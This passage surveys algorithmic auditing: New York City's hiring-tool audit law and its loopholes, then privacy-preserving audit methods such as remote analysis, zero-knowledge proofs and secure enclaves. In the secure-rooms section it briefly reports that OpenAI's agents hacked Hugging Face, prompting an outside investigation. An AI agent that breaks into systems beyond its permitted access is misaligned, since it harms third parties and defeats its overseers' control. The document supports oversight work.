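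A hired auditor usually has to negotiate the missing rights in the contract, because no law supplies them. Raji and colleagues describe two agreements that went badly. The hiring-software company Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask, and HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. A better contract would state which records the auditor gets and for what period, and would let the auditor draw the sample, publish the results without the company's approval, and report any data requests the company refused. A company has little reason to accept such terms unless a regulator or a customer insists on them.

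### Legal threats against researchers

Researchers without a contract often collect data from volunteers or from a company's website, and some companies have threatened them for it. Raji and colleagues report that, before 2022, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that were investigating it.

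The companies usually say that the researchers are violating users' privacy or the companies' intellectual property. Privacy is a serious concern when a tool collects information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a volunteer's friends. But companies have overstated it. Facebook cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission when it disabled the New York researchers' accounts in 2021. The commission's acting head of consumer protection wrote to the company that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

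A legal threat can end a project even if the company would lose in court, because a small research group may not be able to afford the case. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting only what they need, getting volunteers' consent and taking legal advice before they start, but they can't remove it. Zaccour and colleagues therefore call for legal protection for third-party auditors as well as better access to data.

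## New York City's required audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited, but its law does little to help auditors get the data they need. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from screening candidates for jobs or promotions with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

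These duties fall on employers, although vendors build most of the tools and often hold the data. The law gives auditors no right to demand records from employers or vendors. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### What auditors must calculate

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories give up to 23 impact ratios. The law does not require any test for age or disability.

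An auditor therefore needs only the tool's outputs and each person's sex and race, not outcome records.

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the median as the cutoff, even if the employer's own cutoff is much higher. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 3% of the women and 7% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

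The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Because the threshold is a share of the data, an auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. In one of the rule's examples, which has 168 applicants, a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men is above the threshold. Three of them scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If the fourth had as well, every other group's impact ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

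For applicants whose race or sex is unknown, the auditor only has to report how many there are.

### Which data auditors may use

The rule normally requires historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool by one or more employers. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it has also given the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool.

The rule allows auditors to use test data, meaning any data other than historical data, when there are not enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from. In the rule's examples, six months of data from one employment agency are not enough, but three years of data from one employer are enough.

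The rule does not define "statistically significant" or set a minimum number of applicants. Statistical significance is a poor standard for choosing data because it normally describes a result. Even a million records from a perfectly fair tool should usually show no significant gap between groups. A limit on the margin of error for each group would have been clearer.

The rule also does not specify how auditors should choose records from a larger file, how recent the data must be, or how much of a pooled data set must come from the employer relying on it.

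### How pooling can hide a disparity

When a vendor pools data from several employers, the auditor has more cases from small groups. But the same tool can have different effects at different employers, because they hire for different jobs and set different cutoffs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
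| Small employer | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled data | 1,350 of 4,500 (30%) | 1,275 of 4,500 (28%) | 0.94 |

The small employer selects women at half the rate of men, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.94 because it contributed data to the pool.

Pooling can even reverse a gap. In the next example, most women apply to the employer that selects more people.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
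|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75, against women |
| Second employer | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70, against women |
| Pooled data | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 388 of 1,000 (39%) | 0.72, against men |

Both employers select women at a lower rate than men, but the pooled data appear to show a disadvantage for men. An auditor who knows which employer each record came from can easily check for this by calculating each employer's ratios separately, but the rule does not require it.

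### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There is no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit.

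| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Historical data | 75% of reports |
| Test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| No date for the employer's first use of the tool | 86% of audits |

Some of the test data were useless. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which will produce similar rates for every group if the sample is large enough, whatever the real tool does. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

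The historical data were also hard to interpret because readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had some identical results, and the researchers think they probably drew on the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers could explain this, but the reports did not make clear whether that had happened. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers also found a corresponding report from 2024, and some of these later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones.

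The rule requires public audit results to include the number of applicants in each group. But one vendor, which wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", apparently gave no group sizes in its public report.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing people by sex alone. Some may be due to chance, since an audit can have 23 ratios and some groups are tiny. In the rule's own hiring example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

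### What the missing applicants could change

Several audits were missing race or sex for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are unknown, then

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. The researchers divided each bound by the highest reported selection rate to get a range for the impact ratio.

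In the rule's hiring example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The reported impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Another 250 people had an unknown race or sex. Suppose race is missing for all 250.

| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 170 ÷ 640 = 27%, ratio 0.51 | 420 ÷ 640 = 66%, ratio 1.27 |
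| 38 are Black, the same share as among known applicants | 170 ÷ 428 = 40%, ratio 0.77 | 208 ÷ 428 = 49%, ratio 0.94 |

In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. Gerchick and colleagues say the first assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, so the 70% is best treated as an extreme case. The second is more realistic about who the unknown applicants are, but its lower bound still assumes that the tool rejected all of them. Auditors usually know how many unknown applicants the tool selected. Publishing that number would narrow the range, but the rule does not require it.

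### Getting data from employers and vendors

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July and December 2023. The calculations were easy, but getting the data was often hard. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients blocked access. Some clients released only a little data at first, then gave full access after early results indicated a problem.

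Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing records. One said that if they were acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors interviewed said they would never do this, but a reader of the published summary could not tell whether an auditor had.

Some clients had no data on race or sex and argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, because that is roughly the national split. Groves and colleagues report that the city prohibits inferred demographic data, but that some auditors still guessed race and sex from names.

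The interviews can't show how common these problems were, because the researchers invited 42 people and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. But the accounts are consistent with the gaps in the published reports, and they come from people with a commercial interest in audits looking credible.

### Missing reports and weak enforcement

Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for reports from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers ran checks and surveyed the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

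The other employers may not have been breaking the law. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to.

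The published reports may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer might reasonably fear that a bad result would be used against it in a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. The later collection by Gerchick and colleagues contained more low ratios, but it also could not include audits that employers kept private.

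Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached DCWP. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

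According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the posting of results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the ones with identical results. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without waiting for complaints.

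In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

### The case for the law

The best argument for the law is that it created a public record. Employers seldom volunteer their selection rates by race and sex, and Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their bounds only because the city made employers publish the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown. DCWP added that requirement to the final rule after public comments.

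Compliance is also probably cheap for an employer that already has the data. The auditor needs only counts, not the model or its training data, and can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Several employers can also share an audit. Requiring outcome records would make the audits more informative, but employers would have to wait to see how new hires performed, and they still wouldn't know how the people they rejected would have performed.

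Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to improve how they managed data and AI. One saw it as a pretty awful first attempt that would make later ones better. The law may also have discouraged some employers from using automated tools, as Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It's unclear whether this helps applicants, because the recruiters who replace a tool may also be biased, and the law doesn't require employers to audit them.

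These are decent reasons to keep the law, but they don't justify treating its audits as proof that a tool is fair. The easiest improvements would be to publish each employer's own counts alongside any pooled figures, report the selection rate for unknown applicants, and explain how the auditor chose the records. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central register, which would stop employers from quietly replacing old reports.

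The city does not appear to have changed the law or the rule in 2026, but enforcement may be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale told clients in November to expect more aggressive action from DCWP, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. If the department is also more aggressive about hiring tools, more employers may publish audits, but they could still rely on pooled data that hide a disparity in their own hiring.

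## Analysing data that stay with their holder

An employer that won't send an auditor its applicant records can still let the auditor analyse them. The auditor can work on the employer's premises or send code for the employer to run. Newer methods use cryptography or special hardware to calculate results from records that the auditor never sees. These arrangements can protect personal data and trade secrets, but in most of them the data holder still decides which records to include.

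### Secure rooms

In a secure research environment, the auditor works on the real records in a locked room or through a restricted remote connection, and cannot copy them out. Staff check each table before the auditor can take it away, mainly to make sure it doesn't reveal facts about individuals. If an auditor gets the number of approvals among 40 applicants and then among 39 of them, anyone who knows which applicant was left out can subtract to find the decision on her application. Checkers therefore often withhold small counts, which makes it harder to study groups such as older women from one ethnic minority.

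The main advantage of a secure room is that the auditor can look through the records and notice odd values or missing months. The main weakness is that the holder sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. Goyal and colleagues note that the visit covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Every auditor who accepts redactions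 should make a similar statement, because readers can't judge the redactions themselves.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* points out that on-site work also limits who can audit a system and when. Some companies instead offer a "data clean room", which gives access for a fixed period and then deletes the data and the code, making it hard for other researchers to repeat the study.

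### Remote analysis

In remote analysis, the auditor sends code to the data. EleutherAI, a research group, describes how this can work for private training data:

1. The holder gives the auditor mock data, which have the same columns as the real data but invented values.
2. The auditor writes code and tests it on the mock data.
3. The holder reviews the code and can ask for changes.
4. The holder's server runs the approved code on the real data and returns the result.

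The holder sees the auditor's code, and the auditor sees only the mock data and the results. The holder may also add random noise to the results to protect individuals' privacy.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, set up such a system at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. The work was part of a project that New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced in 2022, and four outside researchers took part. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

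LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, which makes the software that added the noise. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. The researchers could therefore study which posts reached the top, but not which posts LinkedIn ranked lower or left out, however many rows they had.

The project showed that a company can let outsiders study its user logs without handing over the logs. OpenMined later argued that privacy, security and intellectual property were "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That claim goes too far, because the two platforms took part willingly, chose the data and could reject any code they disliked.

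An auditor who has seen only mock data can easily miss errors in the real data. The first code the auditor sends should therefore return the number of rows for each month, the number of missing values in each column, and the highest and lowest values.

### Tests on the evaluator's own data

An evaluator that has its own test data can keep the data and ask developers to send in their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition this way. Developers submit software that fits a standard interface, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not share with them. In 2019, the main set had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, according to NIST. NIST publishes the accuracy of each developer's software but does not describe how the software works.

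By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the test of whether two photographs show the same person, Biometric Update reported. Iris ID, a new entrant, achieved its best rank, 112th, on border-crossing photographs. Its software failed to match 1.08% of the pairs that showed the same person, at a setting that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. At that error rate, a border gate would wrongly reject about 108 of 10,000 genuine travellers.

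The developers can't choose easy cases, but the results may not carry over to a product in use. NIST tests prototypes, and real databases contain rotated images and photographs with several faces, as ID Tech (2024) notes. The method also requires an evaluator with a large, realistic set of cases, and few auditors have thousands of job applications with reliable outcome records. A company with a very valuable model may also refuse to send it.

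### Joint computation on encrypted data

Sometimes one party holds the decisions, another holds the group membership, and neither is allowed to show its records to the other. They can still calculate a result together using secure multi-party computation. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) distinguishes between the parties that supply the inputs, do the computing and receive the result. One organisation can have several of these roles.

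Suppose job candidates tell a trusted service whether they belong to group B. For each candidate, the service gives the employer a random number and gives the auditor another number. The sum of the two numbers ends in 01 if the candidate is in group B and in 00 if not. Neither the employer nor the auditor can work out a candidate's group from its own number alone. The employer tells the auditor which candidates it selected, using code numbers instead of names.

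| Selected candidate | In group B? | Employer's number | Auditor's number | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 62 | 39 | 01 |
| Second | No | 17 | 83 | 00 |
| Third | Yes | 85 | 16 | 01 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 64 | 38 | 02 |

The employer and the auditor each add up their own column and exchange only the totals. They learn that two of the selected candidates belong to group B, but not which two. If they do the same for all the candidates, they can calculate each group's selection rate. Real systems use much larger numbers.

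*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines an arrangement of this kind, in which candidates can volunteer their data once hiring is over, so the employer never has to keep a file of its applicants' ethnicity. However, volunteers can be a biased sample, as in the surveys described earlier. The total can also reveal a person's group if the employer selected only one candidate, and the employer and the auditor could break the secrecy by combining their numbers.

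The same approach can hide a model. *PrivFair* (2022) splits one party's model and another party's audit data among several servers, which run the model together without any single server learning either. This takes far more computing than adding up columns. *Blind Justice* (2018) had already proposed a similar way for a regulator to certify a company's model.

Auditors who each have a few test cases can pool their evidence without encryption. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the system with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases from each group and the number of positive outputs for each group. In one experiment, 20 auditors measured the gap between two groups in a language model's decisions on online comments. The middle 90% of their separate estimates spanned 14 percentage points when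 the auditors had similar cases, but 181 points when their cases were very different. Many auditors with very different cases found a gap in the wrong direction.

Averaging the 20 gaps would not fix this, because an auditor with three cases from a group would count as much as one with 300. Adding up the counts before calculating the gap gives the exact gap for all the cases together. That figure describes the system's users only if the combined cases represent them. Participants could also supply false counts, so Biswas and colleagues give less weight to those whose reports are inconsistent over time.

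### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a calculation on secret data gave the result the company reports. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the data, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one record would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the records from it. The company then runs the calculation and produces a proof, which the auditor checks with software. If the company had used a different file or reported a false result, the check would almost certainly fail.

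In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested this on American mortgage applications from 2022. Their model predicts approval from income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan amount relative to the property's value. They wanted to prove the gap in predicted approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants. They played both the bank and the examiner.

1. A published string of characters determined which 32,768 applications went into the test. The sample had 26,602 white and 6,166 nonwhite applicants, the same proportions as the full test data.
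2. The bank divided the sample into 32 batches of 1,024, because adding up larger numbers of cases inside one proof caused serious errors.
3. For each batch, the bank produced a proof of the counts for each group.
4. The examiner checked the 32 proofs, added up the counts and calculated the gap.

The proved gap was 6.24 percentage points, and the true gap in all 102,477 test cases was 6.53. Chance variation in the sample easily explains the difference. An earlier attempt with 1,024 applications gave 14.6 points when the true figure was 9.1, so even a valid proof can give an inaccurate estimate if the sample is too small.

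At first, one batch repeatedly failed to produce a proof. Uddin and colleagues traced the failure to a single application with an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. They then limited extreme values in all applications, and the true gap fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. They attribute the fall to that one record, although the new rule affected about 1% of the values of every input. If the batch had not failed, the examiner would probably have received valid proofs of a distorted figure.

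Proving every prediction takes too long for large models, so *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead proves an upper limit on the gap between groups. It calculates the limit from the model's parameters and a few facts about the applicants, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. The limit holds for any set of applicants that fits those facts. But if the facts come from a census, they may not fit the people who actually apply. The true gap could also be far below the limit, so a high limit is not evidence of unfairness.

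The newest work covers language models. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company fingerprints its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to them. The company then proves how well the model predicts those texts, or how much its performance differs between two groups of texts.

| Work | Statement proved | Model | Time to produce the proof |
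|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Gap in 32,768 decisions | Four inputs | About 2 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Upper limit on the gap | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Result on one text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Result on one text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

Liang and colleagues got their figures by adding up the times for separate components on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer. Each figure is for a text of 512 tokens, or word pieces. Proving results on 1,000 such texts one by one would take about 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and 36 hours for the largest. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. These times are manageable for an occasional audit, but the leading models of 2026 are far larger.

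Proofs could also help with questions about training data that an auditor can't answer by querying a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer fingerprints its training data and its model and proves that the model came from those data. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs. However, proofs of training are slow to produce. Liang and colleagues cite figures showing that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network of 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

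### Keeping both the test and the model secret

In remote analysis, the company can read the auditor's code, and in the language-model proofs it sees the test texts. It could then train its next model on those texts, perhaps by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. The company wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its test items and methods, but each needs information the other wants to keep secret. They find that proposals for outside access rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

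In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem with a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

1. One side rents the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but not to look inside.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side compares this with the software it agreed to.
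3. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts cannot send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

In one trial, evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of secret prompts about harmful content. An earlier trial, in 2024, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data, so neither side risked revealing anything sensitive.

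AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also verified the chip's signature. The paper, half of whose authors work at Google, acknowledges both limits. Trask and colleagues say computing is no longer the main bottleneck, because legal agreements and code review take more effort.

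Uddin and colleagues compare enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs. Enclaves run at almost normal speed, but their users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found security flaws in such chips. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in a manufacturer, but they are much slower. Enclaves currently seem more practical for large models.

With either method, an evaluator may not know whether the tested model is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The evaluator would still need a reliable way to confirm which version the company is running.

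### Checking where the data came from

An auditor can calculate correctly from incomplete records and still be badly wrong about the system. The lender from the earlier examples might, for instance, give the auditor a file that leaves out 800 rejected minority applications, perhaps because one branch stores them separately.

| | All applications | Applications in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approved | 29,100 of 97,000 (30%) | 29,100 of 97,000 (30%) |
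| Minority approved | 720 of 3,000 (24%) | 720 of 2,200 (33%) |
| Gap | 6 points against the minority | 3 points in the minority's favour |

The file is missing only 0.8% of the applications, but their absence reverses the gap. The lender could produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of the wrong figure, and a random sample from the file would probably support that figure.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still has to check |
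|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Whether the files have visible gaps or strange values | Whether the holder supplied every file |
| Remote analysis | The same, if the holder approves code to look for them | Whether the server holds all the real data |
| Sequestered test | Where every test case came from | Whether the cases resemble real use |
| Joint computation | That the total follows from the inputs, if the method guards against cheating | Whether the inputs are true and complete |
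| Zero-knowledge proof | That the result comes from the fingerprinted file | Whether that file was complete |
| Secure enclave | Which software processed the data | Whether the model is the one in use |

The simplest check is to compare the file's totals with figures recorded for another purpose. If the lender had reported 100,000 applications to its regulator and the file contained only 99,200, the auditor would see that 800 were missing. Comparing totals by month, branch and decision would help to find them. For a hiring tool, the vendor's invoices might show how many candidates it screened. Comparing totals makes large omissions harder to overlook, but matching totals do not prove that each record is accurate.

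Uddin and colleagues propose that a bank publish a fingerprint of its entire pool of records with its regular filing, before it knows which records an examiner will choose. They have not built this part. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed the pool after the filing, but not whether the pool was complete at the time.

Once the pool is fixed, the auditor should draw the sample. Uddin and colleagues suggest using random numbers from a public source, on a date set in advance, so that neither side can influence the choice. The auditor can then compare the sampled records with the original applications. This comparison will not reveal records missing from the pool, so the auditor should also start from an outside list of applicants and look for them in the file. In the lender example, 35% of rejected minority applicants are missing. If the auditor looked for ten randomly chosen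 rejected minority applicants, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one was missing.

Checking outcomes can be expensive, for instance if experts must judge every output. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the company can do most of this work without the auditor trusting it. Suppose the auditor collects 400 new cases, enough to estimate an error rate to within about 5 percentage points. The company marks each output right or wrong, and the auditor rechecks a random 60. If the company's error rate is off by 5 points, at least 5% of its marks must be wrong, and the chance that all 60 rechecked marks are right is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor judges only 60 outputs but still collects all 400 cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, help from the company can't much reduce the number of new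 cases the auditor needs. They also assume that the auditor collects the cases after the developer has finished the model.

*Verifiable Fairness* (2023) suggests getting the outcome records from a source independent of the audited organisation, as ProPublica did with court records. Anyone who handles evidence before the auditor sees it could alter it, so records that different organisations keep for different reasons are especially useful.

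*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes an audit method that needs no separate test file. The company proves that the gap between groups stayed below a public limit for the queries its clients sent, and the method is designed to prevent the company from falsifying the record of those queries. The audit covers the people the system served, but it requires each client's group membership.

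## How privacy measures change audit results

Before sharing records with an auditor, an organisation usually takes steps to protect the people in them. The simplest is data minimisation, such as sharing fewer records or columns. The organisation can also add random noise to its figures or replace the records with artificial ones. Any of these can change the gap the auditor measures between groups. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to find out by how much.

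The researchers used two public data sets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the simulated organisation used it to train a model to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept the rest for the audit, about 7,750 parole records and 66,500 health records. They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. They audited the complete records to get a baseline 95% interval for the racial gap, then degraded the audit data in five ways, depending on the auditor's access.

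| What the auditor received | How the researchers degraded it |
|---|---|
| A confusion matrix for each group | Fewer cases; random noise |
| Individual records with the model's outputs | Fewer cases; missing columns; values missing from one group; synthetic records |
| Individual records without outputs, plus the model's type and settings | The same four, and the auditor had to train a copy of the model |

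Neither model had a large racial gap, so the researchers created large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. Group membership then depended directly on the model's output, which is unusual in real data, so the large-gap results are a less reliable guide to real audits.

For each degraded audit, the researchers checked whether the auditor would see a gap that did not exist, miss a real one or get its direction wrong. They also counted how many estimates fell within the baseline interval. If the true gap is 7 points and the baseline interval runs from 5 to 9, an estimate of 4 points falls outside it, but the auditor would still correctly conclude which group is worse off.

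### The Dutch childcare-benefit inquiry

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). After dozens of parents complained of discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights demanded data on everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018.

The institute had more than confusion matrices for this inquiry, although Zaccour and colleagues describe it as an audit from confusion matrices alone. According to the institute's report, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), its staff analysed individual records at the tax administration's offices, on laptops that the administration supplied. The records gave each person's nationality,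 sex, number of children and type of childcare, and whether each of four methods had selected the person for a check. They did not show who had been entitled to the benefit, so the institute could compare selection rates but not error rates.

The main comparison covers 527,838 recipients in 2014. The institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign or second nationality or had come to the Netherlands since 1989.

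| Reason for the check | Foreign origin | Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 2.69% | 0.33% |
| High benefit amount | 2.63% | 0.48% |
| Fraud investigation of a childcare provider | 1.05% | 0.07% |
| Check before the final award | 16.56% | 10.37% |

The odds ratio for the risk model was 8.39. The institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination, which means the tax administration has to prove in each case that it did not discriminate.

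The tax administration could have supplied everything in this table as counts. The individual records were useful for follow-up questions. The institute tested whether the difference came from the type of childcare, the parent's sex or the number of children, and found that it did not. Among parents who used only childminders, for instance, the administration checked 19% of those of foreign origin and 8% of the others. With counts alone, the institute would have had to request each of these breakdowns separately.

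### Random noise in group counts

Even counts can reveal something about a person, for example when someone compares two tables that differ by one applicant. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. The data holder chooses a number ε (epsilon), called the privacy budget. For every person and every possible result,

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

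and the same holds with the two sides swapped. At ε = 0.5, including someone's record makes any published result at most 1.65 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism, which draws the noise x from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero:

probability density of x = (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. Shifting the Laplace noise curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the most that ε-differential privacy allows. The noise has scale 1/ε, so 95% of draws are within about 3/ε of zero.

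Suppose a lender publishes noisy approval counts for two groups whose sizes the auditor already knows. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and is usually no more than 6.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30 | 3,000 |
| Approved | 7 (23%) | 720 (24%) |
| Likely published count at ε = 0.5 | 1 to 13 | 714 to 726 |
| Approval rate the auditor would calculate | 3% to 43% | 23.8% to 24.2% |

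The noise makes the small group's rate useless but barely affects the large group's. At ε = 0.05, the noise could reach 60, and even the large group's rate could be anywhere from 22% to 26%.

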